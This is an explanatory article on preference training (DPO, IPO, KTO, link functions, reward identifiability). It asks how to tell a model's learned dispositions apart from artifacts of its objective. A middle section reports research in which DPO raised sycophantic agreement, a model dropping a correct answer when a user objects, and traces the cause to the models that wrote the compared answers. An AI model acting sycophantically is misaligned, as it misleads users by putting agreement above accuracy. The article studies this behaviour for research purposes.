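# Telling a model's learned values apart from artifacts of its training objective

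## What goes into a model trained on preferences?

During preference training, developers collect judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better, then adjust the language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The trained model ends up with dispositions, which are stable tendencies that hold across many prompts, such as leaning to one side of a political question or writing at length where a short reply would do. Some dispositions match what the judges wanted and others have a different origin, but the model's answers alone are not enough to tell them apart.

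In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe a base model that responds neutrally to the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" After training, the same model more often supports immigration. They classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and average the probability of each stance over many prompts on the topic. "More often" means that the average probability of support has gone up.

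An evaluator now has to explain why the model favours immigration. The judges may have preferred answers that favoured it. They may have had no view, and the lean may have come from example answers used in an earlier stage of training. Or the judges may have leaned slightly that way, and the formula used to train the model on their choices made that lean much stronger.

### From raw text to a reward model

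In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and the resulting base model already has leanings that reflect those documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model on example answers, raising the probability of each answer given its prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. Labellers wrote many of the examples.

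The next input is a set of comparisons between answers, also called preference data. InstructGPT's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the data contains a good deal of disagreement before any modelling starts.

A comparison consists of a pair of texts and a label that marks the winner. The texts can come from sources other than the model being trained, and the label can be assigned without a person judging the pair. One example is the preference data for Olmo 3, a recent family of open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half the pairs in this data contain one answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a very small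 model, Qwen3-0.6B. In these pairs, a fixed rule labels the large model's answer the winner.

Training needs numbers, and a comparison supplies only a choice. Developers bridge the gap with a choice model, an assumption about how hidden scores produce the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

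$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "wins against", so the left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. The hidden score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The function that turns the score difference into a probability is called the link function, and the logistic curve is one option among several.

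The reward model is a network that supplies the scores. Developers often start from the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

### Chasing reward on a leash

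The last step changes the language model itself. It pulls in two directions, toward high scores and back toward the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts, and the inner one is an average over answers that $\pi$ generates. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over $\pi$'s answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows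 as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This penalty is the KL anchor, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early paper that uses it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the usual reasons for keeping it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can end up giving only a handful of high-scoring replies.

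The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of the answer's score, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we can rewrite the quantity inside the large brackets of the objective, for any single prompt, as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

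Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes $Z(x)$ and shows what the evaluator is up against:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose a question about immigration has only two possible answers, one supportive and one neutral. If the supportive answer scores one point higher and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If the SFT model gave that answer 30% of the time, the finished model gives it 54% of the time. If the SFT model gave it 5% of the time, that rises to only 13%, even though the judgements and the objective are the same. Doubling the score lead has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only their ratio matters.

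Actual training only approximates this optimum. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts the language model step by step toward the better-scoring ones. They also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because preference training had made it worse at some standard language tasks.

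### How DPO folds the steps together

Rafailov's team noticed that the exact solution also works in reverse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method they built on this, needs no separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels in the difference. What remains is the probability of a choice with no reward model in it. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and choose the weights that make the recorded comparisons $\mathcal{C}$ most probable. That is the DPO loss:

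$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{C}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. DPO removes the separate reward network but keeps the assumptions, because its single loss still contains the logistic link, the reference model and $\beta$.

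Notation varies between papers, so values of $\beta$ may not be directly comparable. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by $\beta$ in the exponent, whereas the formula above divides by it, so a large $\beta$ in that paper means a loose anchor.

Preference training is also no longer the last stage in many pipelines. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes running DPO after SFT, then adding reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the paper's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, that final stage gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. A disposition in such a model may therefore have arisen before, during or after preference training.

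### Where a disposition can enter

Preference training and the stages before it contain six candidate sources. The right-hand column gives one way each could have raised support for immigration in the opening case.

| Source | What it consists of | How it could raise support for immigration |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Which answer won each comparison | Judges picked the pro-immigration answer more often |
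| The texts compared | The answers on offer, and whoever or whatever wrote them | The better-written answers came from a model that leans that way |
| The choice model and its link function | The step from choices to scores | The fit turned a divided vote into a clear score lead |
| The KL anchor | $\beta$ and the divergence penalty | A weak anchor let a small score lead move the model a long way |
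| The rest of the loss | Length corrections, margins, added terms | A term favoured long answers, and the long ones were mostly supportive |
| The starting model | Pretraining and SFT | The SFT examples leaned that way already |

The texts are the easiest of these to overlook. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no example of the behaviour and only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. The increase came from a difference between the models that wrote the answers, which reading the pairs one by one would not have revealed. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the winning answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the losing ones. When the team trained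 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result ($R^2 = 0.76$).

The starting model also affects reward models, which are built from language models, so their scores don't depend only on the judges' choices. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. Given the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

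The evaluation method can add a false pattern on top of all six. Bhatia and colleagues appended the word "Response:" to prompts for base models but not for trained ones. This was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it means that comparing a base model with a trained one changes the prompt as well as the training. They also used GPT-4o to classify stances. Two of them checked 100 cases and found 92% agreement, which is good enough for measuring large shifts but does not rule out a small systematic error, such as the classifier mistaking a warmer tone for support.

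Other measurements change with the wording or format. Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 ways of challenging the model's answer. When they tried six more challenges that named a specific wrong answer, every model was more sycophantic, though their ranking stayed mostly the same. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two demographic groups in known proportions. The models exaggerated the majority group's share when they answered directly, but stayed close to the true proportions when they reasoned first. An evaluator who tested only direct answers would have reported a much stronger disposition than one who let the models reason first.

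### What "comes from" means

To say that a disposition comes from the labels is a causal claim, and the practical way to define it is by intervention. The idea is an old one in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that define causes as things we could manipulate to change their effects. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Rewriting History*. They return to an earlier checkpoint, alter the training documents they suspect of causing a behavior, repeat that stretch of training and compare the result with the original. The size of the difference measures how strongly those documents caused the behavior.

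Their experiments concern pretraining, but the same definition carries over to preferences. Let $d(\ell, t, o, s)$ be the measured strength of a disposition in a model trained with labels $\ell$, texts $t$, objective $o$ and starting model $s$. The objective is everything that training optimises: the loss, the choice model, the penalties and their settings. The disposition depends on the labels if

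$$d(\ell', t, o, s) \neq d(\ell, t, o, s)$$

for some changed labels $\ell'$, with all else equal. It depends on the objective if

$$d(\ell, t, o', s) \neq d(\ell, t, o, s)$$

for some changed objective $o'$. In practice the gap has to exceed the ordinary variation between repeated runs. A disposition that passes the second test is an artifact of the objective. The texts and the starting model each have a test of the same form.

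As Nadkarni and colleagues point out, an intervention can reveal a real cause of a behaviour without revealing the only one, and the behaviour may persist after that cause is removed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, both the data and the training method affected a model's answers. They prepared eleven mixtures of the two groups' opinions, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and five sequences of training methods. With the method fixed, changing the mixture moved the model's answers toward whichever group had the larger share. Changing the method while keeping the same mixture altered how far the model overshot that share. Because the method acts on whatever imbalance the mixture contains, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the final lean.

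In the sycophancy experiments, Blank and colleagues kept the texts and the DPO objective but reversed the labels on the pairs from the two Qwen models. The sycophancy rate fell from 35% to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that it depends on the labels. They then kept the original data and changed the objective. Six other methods that contrast a winner with a loser gave rates at or above DPO's, while plain SFT on the winning answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. SFT also ignores the losing texts, so this last swap changed how much of the data the training used as well as the loss. A negative result covers only the alternatives tested, so an evaluator who had tried only the six contrastive methods might have concluded that the objective had no part in raising the rate.

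The distinction matters because it determines the remedy. If the labels or texts are at fault, the developer needs new data, since a different loss may learn the same fault again, but fresh comparisons of the same kind will reproduce a problem caused by the objective. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that needed both repairs. From GPT-5.1 on, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the reward signal meant to encourage that personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. But the habit had spread beyond the setting, and the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

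Filtering does not always remove a behavior, even when the data are its source. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing undesirable examples from SFT data often does surprisingly little. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the preference pairs most associated with sycophancy, and the rate of sycophancy did not fall. They suggest intervening earlier, by choosing the models that write the answers so that winning and losing answers come from similarly sycophantic models.

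## What do comparisons fix, and what does the link function add?

Suppose a developer could ask any number of people to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. This would give a complete table of win rates, but the scores would still depend on the choice model. The trained model's dispositions can therefore reflect the choice model as well as people's choices.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

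Adding a constant, such as 10, to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the differences between those scores nor the predicted choices. Fang and colleagues describe the usual ways to set this constant, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero. The constant has no effect on the trained language model, because it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. But it misleads anyone who reads the scores as grades. If a medical answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, that is no reason to think the medical answer is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.

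A similar problem arises within a single prompt if judges never compare one group of answers with another, either directly or through a chain of other answers. The comparisons then leave a separate constant undetermined for each group. A reward network will still score both groups, but how their scores compare depends on how the network generalises.

Comparisons also leave the unit of the scores open. A common way to derive a choice model is to suppose that a judge perceives each answer's value with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If $s$ measures the size of the errors and $F$ is the link function,

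$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s}\right)$$

Doubling $s$ and every score together leaves the probability unchanged, so strong preferences with careless judging look the same as weak preferences with careful judging. The Bradley–Terry model sets $s$ to 1. Two panels might agree that answer A is two points better than B, but the careful panel ($s = 1$) picks A 88% of the time and the hurried panel ($s = 2$) picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gap is then two points for the careful panel and one point for the hurried panel. With $\beta = 1$, training on the careful panel's choices multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, while training on the hurried panel's choices multiplies them by 2.7. An evaluator would find a stronger disposition in the model trained on the careful panel's choices, although both panels value the answers identically.

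*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids this by fixing how far the model may diverge from the reference model instead of fixing $\beta$. The unit then doesn't matter, because $\beta$ changes to compensate for any change in the unit.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data can reveal about a reward function. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of that data can tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless if optimising either function leads to the same behaviour. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, and a judge compares the total rewards of two such paths, or of fragments of them.

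| What the judge compares | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with logistic noise of known size | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole paths, with logistic noise of known size | Potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Fragments, without noise | The unit, and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
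| Lotteries over whole paths | The unit, potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel along a path except the starting state's. When judges compare paths from different starting states, that bonus must be the same for all of them to leave the comparisons unchanged. Judges of language models compare answers to the same prompt, so the bonus can vary from prompt to prompt, and it is the same free constant as before. If a developer treats each token as a step, shaping also means they cannot tell from judgements of whole answers which sentence the reward came from.

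Comparisons from a noisy judge reveal more about reward than comparisons from a perfect one. A perfect judge always picks the better path, however small or large the gap in reward. A judge with logistic noise makes fewer mistakes as the gap widens, so the error rate shows the gap's size. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Their results also fix the unit of reward by treating the noise level as known, and the zero point by allowing comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. Ordinary preference data for language models supply neither a known noise level nor such comparisons.

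The answer also depends on what judges are assumed to compare. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) supposes that they compare how far each fragment falls short of the best available behaviour. It proves that, under this model, choices identify the reward function with or without noise.

### Preferences or mistakes?

These results assume that the choice model is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Someone who pursues $R$ competently also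 behaves exactly like someone who tries to maximise $-R$ but systematically does the opposite. A panel that picks A over B 80% of the time may prefer A and err in 20% of cases, or prefer B and err in 80%.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are shorter than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and has the behaviour built in. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to consider only "reasonable" languages. The result that any reward function fits any behaviour needs no such restriction, and it means that an observer must assume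 something about how people choose.

Later work recovers preferences from imperfect choosers by making assumptions of this kind. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and shows how to identify how they weigh two types of mistake, even if they decide suboptimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that a person's choices improve over time. They obtain guarantees for some versions of the problem and prove that guarantees are impossible for others.

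All the losses below assume that judges tend to choose what they prefer, so an evaluator cannot test that assumption by swapping one loss for another.

### Comparing two sets of scores

Suppose an evaluator trains two reward models on the same comparisons with different losses and wants to know whether the models learned the same thing. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's would mix real disagreements with differences in the scores' additive constant and unit.

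*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes these conventions. It first converts each reward function to a standard form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and converts it to a distance:

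$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. When each answer is a single step, the standard form is the score minus the average score for that prompt. If one reward model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0 and another scores them 13, 11.5 and 10, subtracting the averages gives 1, 0 and −1 for the first model and 1.5, 0 and −1.5 for the second. These correlate perfectly, so the distance is zero.

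Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance converts each reward function to a standard form, divides it by its overall size to remove the unit, and measures how far apart the results are. The standard form also ignores shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's expected reward unchanged. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, which is the most an agent could lose by optimising one function when the other is correct. *STARC* also proves that EPIC gives neither bound under the paper's definition of regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves an upper bound for EPIC, but only for optimal policies.

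EPIC also has a practical difficulty. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that computing its standard form requires scores for situations outside the reward model's training data, where the scores may be inaccurate. Someone evaluating a language model faces the same problem when deciding which answers to average over.

Two sets of scores at a distance of zero can still produce different language models. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 4, 2, 0 are equivalent under EPIC and STARC, but at the same $\beta$ the second set moves the model further from the reference model. The evaluator has to rescale $\beta$ along with the scores, or compare models that have moved equally far from the reference model.

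### The link functions in use

Let the gap $z$ be the winner's score minus the loser's. Each loss is a function $f(z)$, and training changes the gap in proportion to $-f'(z)$, labeled "push" in the table. The gap widens when the push is positive and narrows when it is negative. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density.

| Link | Loss | Push | At $z=-4$ | At $z=0$ | At $z=4$ |
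|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry, DPO) | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(-z)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | $-\log\Phi(z)$ | $\varphi(z)/\Phi(z)$ | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
| Identity (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | $2(1-z)$ | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 below $z=1$, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| KTO, for one good answer | $1-\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

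In the KTO row, $z$ compares a single answer with a reference point instead of a losing answer. The logistic and normal links differ only in the distribution of the judges' errors. Normal errors give the normal link, which is Thurstone's model, and errors from the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution give the logistic link, which is Bradley–Terry.

The column for $z = -4$ shows how each loss treats a pair that the model gets badly wrong, perhaps because it was mislabeled. The gradient is more than four times as large under the normal link as under the logistic, and ten times as large under the identity link. Under KTO it is almost zero, so bad labels have little effect, but the model may also fail to learn unusual preferences that are genuine.

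The identity link comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They write preference training without scores, as a trade-off between winning comparisons and staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

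Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison, $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, choosing $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$ gives the same optimum as DPO and as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. This function rises steeply near certainty, so raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so each percentage point counts equally.

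An answer's score under IPO is therefore its average win rate against $\mu$, which depends on the opponents it faces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the exact solution to separate the effect of $\mu$ from that of the reference model. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 94%. If the three answers appear equally often as opponents, A's average win rate exceeds B's by 25 percentage points. If C makes up 80% of the opponents and A and B 10% each, the lead shrinks to 17 points, although the preferences are the same. A correct Bradley–Terry model would give the same gap in both cases.

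Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) starts from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take its value function for an outcome $z$ relative to a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & z\ge z_0\\ -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & z<z_0\end{cases}$$

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median estimates are $\alpha = 0.88$ for the exponent and $\lambda = 2.25$ for the loss weight, so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces the curve with a logistic one. It also replaces $\lambda$ with separate weights for good and bad answers. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. *SLIME* (2026) writes the loss as $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big)$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$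 for an undesirable one, where $r$ is the log of the answer's probability relative to the reference model.

These weights can determine whether training favours or suppresses an answer. Suppose judges approve of an answer 60% of the time. With $z_0$ held fixed, raising the answer's probability lowers the average loss only if $0.6\,\lambda_D$ exceeds $0.4\,\lambda_U$. Training therefore favours the answer when the weights are equal, but suppresses it when $\lambda_U$ is set to 2.25 times $\lambda_D$ to match the human estimate. A disposition that reverses when only the weights change is clearly an artifact of the objective.

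### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, put the pairwise methods into a single formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

Here $\beta\rho$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, so training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{\rho}$.

The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives the comparison part of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Other classification losses give methods that no one had used for preferences. KTO falls outside the family because it evaluates answers one at a time. For any $f$ in the family, minimising this loss gives the same model as fitting a reward model with $f$ and then solving the KL-anchored objective exactly.

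The formula also shows why $\beta$ does not mean the same thing in each method. At the start of training $\rho$ is close to zero, and

$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The term in $\rho$ pushes the model toward winning answers, and the term in $\rho^2$ keeps it near the reference. Their relative strength depends on $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is $\beta$ for the squared loss and $\beta/2$ for the logistic loss. DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ therefore starts training with about the same pull toward the reference as the squared loss with $\beta = 0.1$. Comparing DPO with IPO at the same nominal $\beta$ changes both the link function and the strength of that pull.

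Tang and colleagues saw the consequence in a summarisation experiment judged by an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The squared loss and a truncated version of it performed best at $\beta$ near 1, and most of the others at about 10. Once they had tuned $\beta$, all the losses reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the starting model. However, two models can score equally on overall quality while differing in tone or stance.

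### A beats B, and B beats C

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and no one has compared A with C. With each link function, the model predicts how often A would beat C by adding the two score gaps and converting the total back to a probability.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. With the logistic link, each win rate means odds of 4 to 1. Adding scores multiplies odds, so A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. With the normal link, 80% corresponds to a gap of 0.842, and doubling the gap gives 95.4%. With a linear link, 80% is 30 points above even, and doubling that gives 110%, which is impossible. IPO avoids the contradiction because it never converts its gaps back into probabilities. If it trained only on the A–B and B–C pairs, it would place A further above C than it places the winner of a single unanimous pair above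 the loser.

A developer would need about 2,500 independent judgements of A against C to tell 94.1% from 95.4% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes the other two win rates are known exactly. If the developer has to estimate all three, they would need about 4,400 judgements of each pair.

Pooling many prompts makes estimating the link more realistic, provided the prompts share the same one. Kallus estimates the link together with the language model. The method relies on the A–C gap being equal to the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. Stretching the scale of the gaps by anything other than a constant factor breaks this equality, so a rich enough set of overlapping comparisons determines the shape of the link. The evidence that this works in practice is so far limited to small demonstrations on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 model.

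It is much easier to discover that all these links are wrong. Every increasing link of this type implies that A's win rate against C is at least the larger of the other two win rates, here 80%. If the true rate were 70%, about 140 comparisons would usually be enough to show that it is below 80%. Changing the link cannot fix this failure, which arises when preferences are cyclic or when the data omit something that the judges' choices depended on.

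### When everyone agrees

Now suppose every judge prefers A to B. The logistic probability approaches 100% only as the score gap grows without limit. In the exact solution of the KL-anchored objective, an infinite gap reduces B's probability to zero for any value of $\beta$, so the anchor has no effect.

Small samples of judgements are often unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that appears as 100% in the data. A pair judged only once is always unanimous. If the true preference for A is 80%, three independent judges would all choose A 51% of the time, and five would do so 33% of the time.

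The gap usually stays far from infinite in training. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-z}$, so for an isolated pair the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and developers stop long before it becomes extreme. Pairs also share the network's weights, so conflicting judgements on similar pairs limit how large the gaps become. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model adds further protection, because in practice it underfits and its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection. How far a DPO model moves on a near-unanimous question may therefore depend on when training stopped, which cannot be determined from the labels or the loss formula.

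IPO keeps the gap $\rho$ finite. Its loss for each pair, $\big(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, is smallest at $\rho = 1/(2\tau)$ and rises if the gap grows further. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often, and the first always beats the other two while the second always beats the third. Under DPO, the first answer's probability rises toward 100% for any $\beta$. Under IPO, it settles at 45% when $\tau = 1$ and at 96% when $\tau = 0.1$, so the reference model still limits how far training moves the probabilities.

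The finite target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that the target is the same for every pair, so IPO pushes harder on pairs where the two answers are close and less on pairs where one is clearly better. The target may also be too small to change which answer the model prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the losing answer strongly enough, IPO can fit the pair perfectly and still leave the loser more probable. With $\tau = 1$, this happens whenever the loser starts out more than 1.65 times as probable as the winner. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss restrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can drift from their original values together.

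Everyone chose A, which could happen whether A is slightly or enormously better, so the votes are not enough to determine which method is right.

### When the choice of link matters

The choice of link function matters little if the evaluator only wants to know which answer in a well-studied pair scores higher. Every increasing, symmetric link gives the higher score to the answer that wins more than half the time, so different links produce the same rankings if the choice model is right and the data are plentiful.

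Older results in statistics extend this to the features behind the scores. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and politeness. Paul Ruud (1983, for discrete choice models) and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan (1989, for regression in general) showed that a fit with the wrong link can still recover the weights up to a common factor. Let $d$ be the difference between two answers' features and $w$ the true weights, and assume that choices depend on $d$ only through $w \cdot d$. Suppose also that, for any other weights $b$, the average of $b \cdot d$ among pairs with the same $w \cdot d$ is a fixed multiple of $w \cdot d$. Then replacing $b \cdot d$ with that average cannot increase the expected value of a convex loss, so the best fit is proportional to $w$, though its scale remains unknown.

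The logistic, normal, squared and hinge losses are all convex in the score gap. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO with fixed features is linear regression, so under the result even a linear fit can find the right direction. The weak point is the condition on averages, which holds when feature differences follow a distribution with elliptical contours, such as the normal, but features of text are often binary, like a refusal, or heavily skewed, like length. The theorem also takes features as given, while neural networks learn them during training.

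Different links produce gaps of different sizes. The next table shows how much the odds of the more popular answer increase when each loss is trained to its optimum on a single pair. To make the links comparable, $\beta$ is set separately for each one so that an 80% majority multiplies the odds by four.

| Link | 55% majority | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.2 | 4 | 99 | no limit |
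| Normal | 1.2 | 4 | 46 | no limit |
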